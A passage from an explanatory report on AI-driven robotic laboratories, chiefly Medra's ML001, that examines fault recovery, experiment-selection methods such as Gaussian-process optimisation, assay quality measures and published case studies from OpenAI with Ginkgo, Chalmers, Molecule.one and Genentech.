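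To repair nine faults in ten, a robot's software must detect them. *Guardian* (2025) describes a model that monitors robots doing general tasks. It correctly identified 76 per cent of failed actions and 91 per cent of successful ones. If a robot arm succeeded at 99 per cent of its actions and repaired every fault this model detected, it would still complete only 62 per cent of its 200-action runs. The model would also raise about 18 false alarms in each run by flagging 9 per cent of the successful actions. A false alarm may waste only a few seconds, but it could ruin a sample if the robot responds by adding a reagent a second time.

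Specialised training helps models detect faults. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 20,000 robot runs in chemistry laboratories, many with deliberate faults. General-purpose models could tell whether a run contained a fault only 47 to 60 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A model trained on the simulated faults was right 91 per cent of the time in familiar scenes, but only 71 per cent with new objects in new surroundings. A second check can also reduce false alarms. The inspection software in *BioMARS* (2025), built for biology experiments, first looks for anything unusual and then compares the image with one of the step done correctly. This cut the false alarm rate from 8.7 to 1.4 per cent, or about three false alarms in a run of 200 actions.

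Noticing a fault is still easier than repairing it. When Wang and colleagues used their model to supervise simulated robots, success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. The largest gain was in pouring, from 32 to 48 per cent, which would be far too low for a real laboratory. Some faults can't be repaired. An arm can go back for a missed pipette tip, but it can't remove a reagent it has mixed into the wrong sample.

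Companies are also trying to automate error recovery. Automata (2026), which makes laboratory automation systems, says it has demonstrated recovery without user intervention, using technology developed with the AI company Anthropic. In *Recova* (2026), by contrast, a software agent chooses among recovery methods and asks a person for help when none of them works. The person's demonstration then becomes training data, so the robot should need less help with similar faults later. Medra could do the same when its system notifies people, but it hasn't said whether it does.

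The simple calculation doesn't account for the fact that faults often come in clusters. If someone puts a rack down crooked, for example, the arm misses every tip in it. With clustering, more runs would be faultless than the formula predicts, but the bad ones would contain many faults. The calculation also doesn't measure how much data each fault loses. A mistake in one well of a 96-well plate may lose only one measurement, while a mistake with the whole plate can lose hundreds.

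The drug company Recursion reports in *Improving Wet Lab Automation with Computer Vision* that a machine in its high-throughput laboratory in Salt Lake City misaligned plates about 5 per cent of the time. An error of one millimetre could make a compound miss the wells, and the company had to discard a third of the affected data. Each plate holds about 1,500 experiments, so a misaligned plate could mean losing around 500. Staff added a camera and an algorithm that let the machine detect the problem and try again. Software can repair this kind of fault well because it is easy to see and the machine can correct it before adding any liquid.

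Recovery from faults is especially important at ML001 because it has so many arms. Suppose a hundred arms each perform one action a minute, with 99 per cent success. The laboratory would average one fault a minute. If the software repaired nine in ten faults, staff would still have to deal with one every ten minutes. Medra would need much better reliability than this to run the laboratory overnight without staff.

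### How many instruments can the robots operate?

Sources disagree on whether Medra's platform can already automate 75 per cent of instruments, and the meaning of the 5 per cent starting point is also unclear. Core Memory uses it for the share of instruments that laboratories can automate, and Giguère for the share that they have automated. These shares may differ, since a laboratory may still operate instruments by hand even if they accept computer commands. Core Memory also gives Lee's goal as 75 per cent of "bio-tech tasks" rather than instruments, and one instrument may be involved in many tasks.

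It also isn't clear what counts as operating an instrument. Live Forever Club describes Medra's robots as reading screens and pushing buttons, and the independent tests suggest that robots can already press buttons and move lids quite reliably. If that is enough, 75 per cent is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker if the robot must also load small tubes into the instrument thousands of times with few mistakes.

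Even if the robots can operate 75 per cent of instruments, they could not complete some protocols without help, because most protocols use several. If a protocol needed five instruments chosen at random, the chance that the robots could operate all five would be 24 per cent. The chance should be higher for real protocols, since Medra has good reason to start with the most common instruments. Customers would learn more from knowing what share of complete protocols ML001 can run without help and how often those runs succeed, but Medra's announcements give neither figure.

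### What people still do at ML001

People still load the supplies, so Medra's claim to run complete experiments "without any human input", as SiliconANGLE reported it, can be true only of the steps after loading. Unpacking is awkward for a robot because it involves flexible bags, tape and packaging that differs between suppliers. A person can unpack supplies for many experiments at once, so this need not limit throughput much if the arms can then work for hours.

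The robots' inability to tell colourless liquids apart may be harder to work around. Water, salt solutions and many antibody samples look the same to people too, which is why scientists label them. Software can track which liquid is in each position, but only if the positions are right at the start. If someone swaps two bottles while loading them, the arms could perform every movement correctly and still run the wrong experiment. Barcodes would catch the swap if the bottles were labelled correctly, but not if someone had filled one with the wrong liquid. To catch that, scientists would have to include control samples, whose correct results they already know.

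## How does the software decide what to try next?

According to Medra, scientists give its AI Experimentalist software a research goal in ordinary language. The software reviews the literature, designs an experiment and directs the robotic arms. It then analyses the results and automatically revises the protocol for the next run, which makes the process a closed loop.

Customers can let the software run by itself or have it wait for a person to approve its changes, according to Core Memory. Approval lets a scientist stop a bad idea before it uses up a scarce sample, but it delays the work. If the software proposes a change at midnight and the scientist reads it at nine, the arms sit idle for nine hours. Medra says scientists stay in control of research goals, which is a weaker promise than control over every change to a protocol.

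The AI Experimentalist is a group of software agents. Medra says it can use leading AI models from other developers alongside scientific agents and prediction models. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) named Medra among the automation companies connecting their systems to its BioNeMo tools. The tools let an agent call specialised programs, for example to predict a protein's structure or estimate how well a molecule fits its target. NVIDIA didn't say which tools Medra uses.

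### The DARPA project

In its project for DARPA, Medra wants its platform to turn goals and written protocols into experiments that machines can run, then measure those experiments, learn from them and improve them over time. The software needs an exact description of each version of a protocol to identify which change improved the result.

*Towards autonomous biology* identifies the ambiguity of written protocols as the main obstacle to letting AI run experiments. Other engineering fields moved decades ago to instructions that can be verified by a compiler, a program that translates and checks code. In *BioProAgent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that details invented by a language model can ruin an experiment or damage equipment. Their system restricts the model's plans with a finite state machine, a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Such rules could prevent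 a centrifuge from starting while its lid is open.

Medra did not name the DARPA programme or say how large the award was. One possible source is DARPA's *Strategic Catalyst Announcement for AI BTO* (2024), which invited proposals on "Autonomous Science" and asked for at least a 1,000-fold increase in the production and organisation of data. But those awards were for at most $300,000 each, and they were due to start in December 2024 and last up to six months. Medra's project would fit only if DARPA had extended an award or started one late.

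DARPA also issued a request for information on autonomous biology on 23 June 2026. The request offered no money, so it can't have paid for Medra's project, and the programme behind that project remains unidentified. In *DARPA Autonomous Science for Biological Applications RFI*, Apadula and Levin summarise the field as still looking for applications in which autonomous laboratories clearly beat conventional methods.

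### Choosing experiments with statistics

Software can choose the next experiment with a statistical optimiser if scientists can describe the options as numbers, such as temperatures or mixing times, and score each result. After a few experiments, the optimiser fits a model that predicts the result of every untested option and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results, so its predictions are less certain for settings further from those the laboratory has tested.

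A second formula, the acquisition function, turns the predictions into a choice. *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* (2025) describes its usual purpose as balancing exploration of uncertain options against exploitation of promising ones. A common example is the upper confidence bound, which GPax's *Acquisition functions*, a software manual, defines as:

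*UCB*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the predicted result for option *x*, *σ* is the standard deviation of the prediction, and *κ* sets how much weight to give uncertainty. The optimiser picks the option with the highest score.

Suppose a laboratory wants the strongest signal from an assay and has mostly tested mixing times of around 30 seconds. The model might then give these predictions:

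| Mixing time | Predicted signal | Standard deviation | Score if *κ* = 0 | Score if *κ* = 1 | Score if *κ* = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 60 | 4 | **60** | 64 | 72 |
| 60 seconds | 52 | 15 | 52 | **67** | 97 |
| 120 seconds | 30 | 25 | 30 | 55 | **105** |

When *κ* is 0, the optimiser ignores uncertainty and stays with 30 seconds. When *κ* is 1, it tries 60 seconds, which has a slightly lower predicted signal but a greater chance of a large improvement. When *κ* is 3, it tries 120 seconds, mainly because the laboratory has little data on long mixing times. After the experiment, the optimiser updates all its predictions and calculates new scores.

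The same approach can account for the time and other resources each experiment requires. *Autonomous Investigations over WS2 and Au{111} with Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2021) describes an automated microscope whose software can consider the resources needed to take each measurement and to move between settings. In a biology laboratory, changing a mixing time takes almost no work, while growing a new batch of cells can take days, so an optimiser that ignored the difference could waste a lot of time.

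### EcoBOT and gpCAM

EcoBOT, an automated plant laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows how this works with real organisms. It is about two metres square and holds more than 150 small, sterile growth chambers. A robot arm carries the chambers to a scanner that images the roots and a camera that photographs the shoots. Berkeley Lab chooses experiments with gpCAM, its own open-source software, which uses a Gaussian process.

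In *EcoBOT*, Andeer, Zwart and colleagues (2025) used the system to study how copper affects the growth of a small grass. They tested seven concentrations of copper sulphate, from 0 to 500 micromolar, on six plants each. After the harvest, gpCAM modelled the relationship between copper and root weight and chose five more concentrations: 137, 263, 349, 406 and 458 micromolar. The researchers tested these on a second group of plants, along with 0 and 500 micromolar again.

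For this choice, gpCAM used a simpler rule than the upper confidence bound. It selected the options with the most uncertain predictions, whether the predicted result was good or bad. That suited the purpose of the experiment, which was to map the effect of copper across the whole range. A drug developer looking for the strongest antibody would usually want a rule that also favours good results.

After the second round, the model's average error fell by 34.9 per cent for roots and 31.6 per cent for shoots. It's hard to say how much of this came from the choice of concentrations. The researchers had 32 usable plants in the first round and 71 across both, and more than twice as much data should improve most models. They also didn't run a comparison in which a person or a random process picked the five concentrations. A person filling the gaps might have chosen similar values, since three of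 the five fall in the widest gap, between 300 and 500 micromolar. The researchers said other methods would probably have worked about as well, according to R&D World's *How EcoBOT's automated plant lab knows where it's guessing*.

The experiment also closed the loop only once, and people still prepared the seedlings, loaded the chambers, and harvested and weighed the plants.

Copper concentration is a single variable, so a person can easily see the gaps. An optimiser should help more when there are many variables. An assay with six settings and five possible values for each has 15,625 combinations, enough to fill 163 plates of 96 wells. Testing them all would rarely be worthwhile, and people find it hard to judge by eye which few hundred to try.

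### Reasoning about causes

An optimiser can search only the options scientists give it. If they give it a range of temperatures and incubation times, it will never suggest adding a mixing step. The *Program and Technical Description* for IGoR, a programme at the US health research agency ARPA-H, describes a similar limit. It says AI-driven laboratories are fast, but only for a narrow set of methods and for goals that are simple to score.

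A language-model agent reads the protocol and the results, lists possible causes of a problem, and looks for an experiment whose result would differ for each one. Suppose every well in a binding assay stays colourless. The enzyme that produces the colour might have stopped working, or the target protein might not have stuck to the plate. The agent could propose adding some of the enzyme directly to the colour-changing chemical. If no colour appears, the enzyme or the chemical is probably faulty, and the laboratory can replace them before testing more antibodies.

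The agent can draw on a huge range of published biology to do this, but its explanations can sound convincing and still be wrong. R&D World contrasts EcoBOT's statistics with language models, which give fluent answers without a reliable measure of confidence. Marcus Noack, who developed gpCAM, told the publication that gpCAM's mathematics can "pretty much rule out large mistakes like a hallucination". That is fair for invented facts, but a Gaussian process can also give wrong predictions with high confidence if its assumptions don't fit. For example, it may smooth over a sudden change, such as a protein falling apart at a certain temperature.

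When it launched in September 2025, Medra said its platform drew on the scientific reasoning of language models, and its description of the AI Experimentalist fits this approach. It hasn't disclosed using a Gaussian process, the upper confidence bound or any other statistical rule for choosing experiments. It may well use one, since Lee says that tuning an assay's settings often takes months, and optimisers are designed for such work. The two methods also combine easily, because a language model can suggest which settings matter and an optimiser can then find good values for them.

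Other companies besides Medra use language models to plan experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes OpenAI and Ginkgo using one to design and revise experiments in an automated laboratory.

### From zero to 70 per cent binding

Lee's main example of the software at work is a customer's test of whether some antibodies would bind to a target protein. She told Core Memory that the first run showed no binding. The software narrowed the problem to two possible explanations and designed a test to tell them apart. It then proposed shaking the sample on a vortex mixer partway through the protocol, and binding rose to more than 70 per cent.

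If the account is accurate, the software did something useful that an optimiser with a fixed list of settings could not have done. But nothing in the account suggests that the antibodies themselves improved. The software changed the protocol, so most likely the antibodies could bind all along and the first version of the assay failed to detect it, perhaps because the antibody and the target had not mixed properly. Repairing an assay is still valuable, because the customer might otherwise have thrown away good antibodies.

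The new step may instead have created a false signal. Vigorous shaking can make some proteins unfold and clump together, and the clumps may stick to surfaces or to proteins other than the target. The first run might also have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a missed reagent, in which case repeating the original protocol would have worked just as well. Core Memory's account doesn't mention any controls or explain what the 70 per cent measures. The figure could be the share of antibodies that bound or the strength of the signal compared with a reference.

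A few controls would separate these explanations:

- **An antibody known to bind the target.** If it also read zero under the original protocol, the assay was faulty. If it gave a strong signal, the problem was specific to the customer's antibodies.
- **An unrelated antibody that shouldn't bind.** If its signal also rose after vortexing, the new step was probably making antibodies stick to anything.
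- **Wells without the target protein.** A signal there would mean that the antibodies were sticking to the plate or to another ingredient.
- **The old and new protocols side by side.** Running both on the same day, with the same reagents, would show whether vortexing made the difference or the first run had simply gone wrong.

The customer could then check the result with a test that works on a different principle, such as one that detects binding without an enzyme or a colour change. Medra seems to see the need for this. In its job advertisement *Scientist, Cell Biology & Antibody Engineering*, it asks for someone to take antibodies from the first screen through to "orthogonal confirmation", meaning confirmation by an independent method. Even a confirmed binder might not block the target's activity or work in living cells, so it would need further assays before it became a drug candidate.

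### How good is the assay?

Controls also let scientists measure the quality of an assay. A common measure is the Z-prime factor, which compares the gap between positive and negative controls with the variation within each group:

*Z′* = 1 − 3(*σ*₊ + *σ*₋) / |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋|

The *μ* terms are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and the *σ* terms are their standard deviations. Suppose the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Then:

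*Z′* = 1 − 3(5 + 3) / |100 − 10| = 1 − 24/90 ≈ 0.73

Nearly all the positive controls should fall within three standard deviations of their average, between 85 and 115, and nearly all the negative controls between 1 and 19. The gap from 19 to 85 is 66 of the 90 units between the two averages, which gives a score of 0.73. A score of 1 would mean no variation, and scientists usually consider 0.5 or more good enough for screening. If the standard deviations rose to 15 and 10, the score would fall to 0.17, and a single reading would often be hard to interpret.

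In Lee's example, the Z-prime factor could have revealed a faulty assay before anyone blamed the antibodies. If the known binder had averaged 12 and the negative controls 10, each with a standard deviation of 3, the score would have been −8. A much higher score after vortexing would have been good evidence that the software had fixed the assay.

A high score wouldn't prove that the customer's antibodies bind, however, because it is calculated only from the controls. A sticky antibody can give a false signal even in an excellent assay. The score can also mislead if it comes from only a few wells, since their standard deviations might be small by chance.

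### When revision creates false results

Software that keeps revising a protocol until a signal appears can find a false one. Suppose an antibody doesn't bind, but each version of the protocol has a 5 per cent chance of giving a positive result through random error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent after five versions and 64 per cent after 20. The software would stop at the first false positive and report a success, even though every revision seemed reasonable.

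People do this too, but an autonomous laboratory can do it faster and with less chance of raising suspicion. A language model can also produce a plausible biological reason for whichever version happened to work. Approval by a scientist helps only if they see all the failed versions as well as the successful one.

Replication is the simplest protection against random error. If the software must repeat each positive result in an independent run, the chance of a false positive for each version falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent. The chance of at least one false positive among 20 versions falls from 64 to about 5 per cent. But an antibody that sticks to plastic will probably do so every time the assay is repeated, so catching that error takes negative controls or a different method.

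Before the software starts work, scientists can also set aside some antibodies that they know do or don't bind. The software tunes the protocol without them, and the scientists then test the final version on them once. A protocol that works only on the samples used for tuning will probably fail this test. The set-aside samples must stay hidden from the software, which could otherwise tune the protocol to suit them too.

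Andeer and colleagues used several of these safeguards with EcoBOT. They grew six plants at each concentration and repeated the copper-free control in both rounds to check that the two groups were comparable. They also tested the model on plants held out of its training, using 30 splits of the data, and confirmed that it did better on the real data than on data with the plant weights shuffled. The splits were a fairly easy test because many held-out plants probably had the same copper concentration as plants in the training set. Holding out whole concentrations would have been a harder test.

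Replication in other laboratories is stronger still, because it can expose mistakes that one laboratory makes every time. Berkeley Lab reports that five laboratories on three continents ran the same experiment with plants and microbes in the type of growth chamber EcoBOT uses, and all saw the same changes in plant growth, root chemistry and bacteria. ML001 could repeat its important results by hand or at a customer's site.

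Medra's process data could also help here. If the platform keeps every version of a protocol with its result, a scientist can count how many attempts came before the successful one and take that into account when judging the result. But a person still has to make that judgement. Peter Andeer told R&D World that people are better than software at deciding whether a result is real or an artefact, and that he expects this to stay true for the foreseeable future.

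### Why biology gives slower feedback than mathematics

AI systems have made rapid progress in mathematics partly because answers can be inexpensive to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that software can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and score them almost instantly, at negligible cost. This has improved results on problems open for decades. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. NVIDIA's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery* makes the same comparison with programming, where developers can run automatic tests to see whether their code works, but no such test exists for a scientific hypothesis.

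EcoBOT's two rounds took six weeks of operating time, a pace that would allow about 17 rounds a year. A binding assay may take only a day, but even then the software can use one round's results to plan the next only a few hundred times a year. Running many experiments in parallel produces more data per round, but it doesn't make cells grow or antibodies bind any faster.

Noise adds to the delay. Suppose the signal from each well has a standard deviation of 10, and a new protocol raises the average by 10. By the usual statistical standards, the laboratory would need to run about 16 wells with each protocol, old and new, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the improvement were only 5, it would need about 63 wells with each, or 126 in total, which is more than a 96-well plate can hold.

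A failed experiment also gives less information than a failed proof. A proof checker can identify the line where the reasoning fails, and it will give the same result every time. A blank well can have several causes unrelated to the antibody, so ML001 will have to use some of its throughput for controls and repeats.

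## What have Medra and similar laboratories achieved so far?

Medra has released customer statements and two case studies, but it doesn't appear to have published a scientific paper, a dataset, an error rate or a comparison of its robots with human technicians. Other laboratories have published much more, and their results show that AI and automation can improve chemical mixtures and reactions, though mostly with equipment quite different from Medra's robotic arms.

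### Medra's own record

The case studies Medra announced at its launch in September 2025 cover its work with Lila Sciences and Addition Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In the announcement, Medra described this work only as advancing scientific discovery. It also said it was helping large drug companies design antibodies, develop gene therapies and run tests on cells.

Medra's website also carries statements from three partners. Francine Gregoire, Addition's chief scientific officer, calls the system one of the most versatile she has seen. Henry Lee, who runs the research organisation Cultivarium, says he reviewed the existing automation systems and found them inflexible. Genentech describes the collaboration as a way to link data, AI and physical laboratory work. Medra promises "precise, accurate, and consistent data" on the website, but none of the three statements includes a measurement.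 The statements may also describe early versions of the platform, since SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that all three organisations had used Medra's systems, which were still under development.

ML001 has a short record. Core Memory reports that its arms were running antibody-binding experiments when it opened in April 2026, and that Lee was proud one robot had learned to open and close a glass door easily. Some other assays were still in development in June. The most specific scientific result so far is Lee's report that binding in the antibody test rose from zero to 70 per cent, but no controls have been published.

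The lack of published results has innocent explanations. The laboratory is new, its customers own their data, and drug companies rarely reveal unfinished projects. But Medra could test its robots without customers' molecules. A technician and a robot could each run ten plates of the same assay with a well-known antibody. Medra could then publish how many plates each spoiled, how often someone had to help the robot, and how much results varied between identical wells.

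Scientists often measure this variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If identical wells give an average signal of 100 with a standard deviation of 8, the coefficient is 8 per cent. A lower coefficient than the technician's would support the website's promise of consistent data.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo's cheaper protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks have published this kind of detail. They connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and asked it to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, scientists break open bacteria and use the contents, called lysate, to make protein outside living cells. They add DNA with the instructions for the protein, along with building blocks, salts and an energy source. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the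 brightness of each mixture to estimate how much protein it had produced.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed 384-well plates. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four wells per mixture and the rest for standards and controls. A program checked that each design used available reagents in permitted amounts. Ginkgo's software converted the design into instructions for the machines, then returned the results to GPT-5, which interpreted them and designed more plates.

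Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes the robots as one-armed machines encased in glass. Their arms move plates between instruments, and specialised machines dispense liquids into the plates' wells. One of these machines uses sound to fire tiny droplets.

The work took six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
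| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any experimental data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and a paper describing the best earlier result; staff improved the lysate and DNA |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The method stayed much the same |
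| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The better-known total of 36,000 covers more than 580 plates, so it must include about 100 plates outside these rounds.

Reports also differ on how long the project took. Scientific American reports two months, while R&D World reports six. According to Smith and colleagues, the whole project took six months and the last three rounds took two.

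The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 achieved by Michael Jewett's group at Stanford. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

The robots found the promising mixtures, but both headline figures come from small tubes that people filled by hand, the format Jewett's group had used. Tubes usually give higher yields than plates, probably because more oxygen reaches the liquid. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates. Smith and colleagues took the figures for Jewett's mixture from his group's paper rather than remaking it alongside their own, so differences between the two laboratories could account for some of the improvement.

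It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of Jewett's mixture, which contained 30 per cent lysate by volume and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. Ginkgo's standard recipe used 25 per cent and 5 nanomolar, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. The published costs and yields imply that spending on lysate and DNA fell from about $1,530 to $1,200 per litre. If the yield had stayed the same, this alone would have cut the cost from $698 to about $560 a gram, which is half of the total saving. But using less lysate might normally reduce the yield, and GPT-5's choice of other ingredients may have prevented that.

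GPT-5's suggestions seem to have been scientifically sensible. Before it received the Stanford paper, it proposed adding ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA, all of which were important in Jewett's mixture. It also found that adding an inexpensive buffer, which keeps the acidity stable, was associated with higher yields. In round 4, the median yield was 0.177 grams per litre with a large extra dose of buffer and 0.057 without any. Smith and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say it needs further testing.

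The researchers didn't compare GPT-5 with a statistical optimiser or a human expert given the same number of plates. The large improvement in round 3 is particularly hard to explain because the model's tools, its data and the biological ingredients all changed at once. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the designs, but the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Asking one model to judge another's experiments may therefore be a poor substitute for running them.

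The improvement may not apply to every protein. Smith and colleagues tried to make 12 other proteins with one of the best mixtures. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Besides loading the machines, people wrote all the protocols for Ginkgo's equipment, bought the reagents GPT-5 suggested and improved the biological ingredients. Early data were noisy, with a coefficient of variation above 40 per cent in some of the first plates. Staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately and changed others that were forming solid particles. The median coefficient then fell to 17 per cent.

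GPT-5 made serious design errors on only two of the 480 plates. On one, it tried to fit in extra reagents and exceeded the planned volume of the wells. On the other, a unit-conversion mistake left only two sugars in each reaction, so the plate produced no protein. This 0.4 per cent error rate covers designs that had passed the automatic checks. It doesn't measure how often the machines failed to carry out a good design.

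### Chalmers University's yeast experiments

Discovering how an organism works is harder than optimising a mixture. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attempted it with Eve, a robot scientist originally designed for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that they updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning, then used it to study baker's yeast.

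In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. Logic software searched it for patterns linking genes to traits, such as resistance to a chemical. A statistical model then connected the patterns to measurements of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses about how the level of an amino acid affects a trait.

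Language models designed experiments to test some of the hypotheses. In a typical experiment, the robots grew yeast with a harmful substance, an added amino acid, both or neither. They measured growth over time, and a mass spectrometer then measured the chemicals inside the cells. The robots also tested a different amino acid as a control, since yeast might respond the same way to any extra nutrient.

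Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine hypotheses:

| Added compound | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear effect |
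| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear effect |

The software correctly predicted the effect on resistance in three of the nine cases. In three others it got the direction wrong, and in the remaining three it predicted an effect that didn't clearly appear. Random guesses would also have been right about three times in nine if higher resistance, lower resistance and no effect had been equally likely. The results don't show much skill at prediction, though the sample is too small to show that the software was no better than guessing.

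The experiments were still useful, because even a wrong prediction could reveal an interaction. For example, lysine helped yeast survive concentrated sugar, although the software had predicted that it would do harm. Arginine made caffeine more harmful and built up inside the cells, both as predicted. This was the only one of the nine hypotheses for which both predictions were right and the control suggested a specific effect.

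The aminoadipate experiment is an example of this loop. After the first formic acid experiment, software looked for chemicals in the cells that were associated with better growth. The researchers then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical they had available. Each additional millimolar improved growth under formic acid by about 7 per cent relative to the growth predicted from the two substances' separate effects. However, both are highly toxic to yeast on their own, so their combined effect is hard to interpret.

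The system also made one experiment unnecessary. The researchers had already used proline as a control with formic acid, so they could test the last hypothesis in the table with existing data.

People prepared solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, transferred files between machines that weren't connected and reviewed the experiments for safety. They also set the limits of the research. Ross King, the study's senior author, says human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and judging the wider importance of results. His system needed little help with individual hypotheses, but it chose them from a narrow range. The language models did poorly with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes getting the direction of an effect wrong.

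### Molecule.one's chemistry projects

Molecule.one has used automation to work on the reactions that produce drug molecules. Its AI system, Maria, directs a laboratory that runs thousands of reactions in tiny volumes. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project that combined Maria with GPT-5.4.

The partners gave the system the broad goal of improving one of several important reactions. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and human chemists chose four from the top of the list. The most successful proposal involved Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon and nitrogen atoms. This reaction usually works poorly with primary sulfonamides, which chemists use to make some cancer drugs and antimicrobials. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

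Maria tested the idea in two cycles totalling 10,080 reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. In the second cycle, the system also found that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well. An average yield of 25 per cent is still low, but the improvement could let chemists make some molecules they would otherwise abandon.

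Chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. Yields rose for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight of them. This is stronger evidence than the automated results alone, because reactions in tiny volumes can behave differently at normal laboratory scale. Four outside experts reviewed the paper, but OpenAI said in June that independent laboratories still needed to reproduce the result.

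Tests in Maria's laboratory supported two of the other three proposals and disproved one. The overall success rate of three in four applies only to ideas that the system ranked highly and chemists selected, so it provides little evidence about the thousands that nobody tested.

The project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski writes on behalf of Molecule.one that the system "operated largely autonomously". OpenAI reports that scientists wrote the prompts, selected the proposals, prepared supplies and corrected some of the plans. For example, they removed a common solvent that they feared would react with some of the oxidants.

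On 30 November 2026, Molecule.one announced a second project, this time with Google DeepMind. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Gemini 4 and Maria took 31 days to conceive and validate a one-pot process, which chemists can carry out in a single container, for making "scaffolds", core structures that they can develop into possible drugs. Fraga (2026) identifies the Gemini model as Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias*.

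*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the scaffolds don't appear in exactly the same form in two large catalogues of molecules. That suggests the process could give drug developers new starting points, though the catalogues may contain close relatives of these scaffolds, and new structures aren't necessarily useful. Outside laboratories have had only a few days since the announcement to try to repeat the work.

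Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, reports that the AI helped choose the area of chemistry, planned the experiments and analysed the results, but that the project would have failed without people. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said that automating a laboratory exposes many small tasks that people normally do without noticing. To deal with this, his company built a laboratory for AI from the start. Medra is attempting the harder task of having robots use equipment designed for people.

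Molecule.one's experience also offers some support for Medra's argument about data. In October 2026, the company said that Maria could predict reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maria learns from a large set of reactions run in Molecule.one's own laboratory. The threefold figure is probably the best case, and Molecule.one sells the system, but the claim fits the evidence from protein models that relevant measurements can be more useful than general knowledge.

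### Genentech and the value of better choices

When AI chooses the experiments and robots run them, it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. Genentech's "lab in the loop" work on antibodies helps separate their effects, because software selected the candidates and conventional laboratories tested them.

In *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*, Frey and colleagues (2025) began with antibodies that already attached to one of four targets, including the breast cancer protein HER2. AI models generated altered versions, predicted their properties and ranked them. Scientists made and tested the selected antibodies, then used the results to improve the models' next choices. After four rounds and more than 1,800 designs, they had found antibodies that bound 3 to 100 times more tightly than the originals for every target.

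That is an average of about 110 designs per target in each round, only slightly more than one 96-well plate. Choosing better designs to test can therefore produce large gains without a hundred robot arms. Repeated rounds of testing probably contributed too, since scientists have long improved antibodies by changing them and keeping the best versions. To measure the AI's contribution, Genentech would have to give human designers the same starting antibodies and the same number of tests.

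Robots could still shorten each round, but only the part that involves handling samples. In a four-week round, for example, three weeks might be spent waiting for DNA to arrive and cells to produce antibodies. Robots that did the remaining week's work twice as fast would shorten the round by half a week, or 12.5 per cent. They would save more time if staff shortages or full schedules often left samples waiting.

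A fair test of both contributions would need four groups, one for each combination of who chooses the experiments (people or software) and who runs them (technicians or robots). None of the projects by OpenAI, Chalmers or Genentech made this comparison. The evidence for better choices is easier to interpret than the evidence for robots, because Genentech changed how it chose experiments but kept the laboratory work conventional.

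### What goes wrong in daily use

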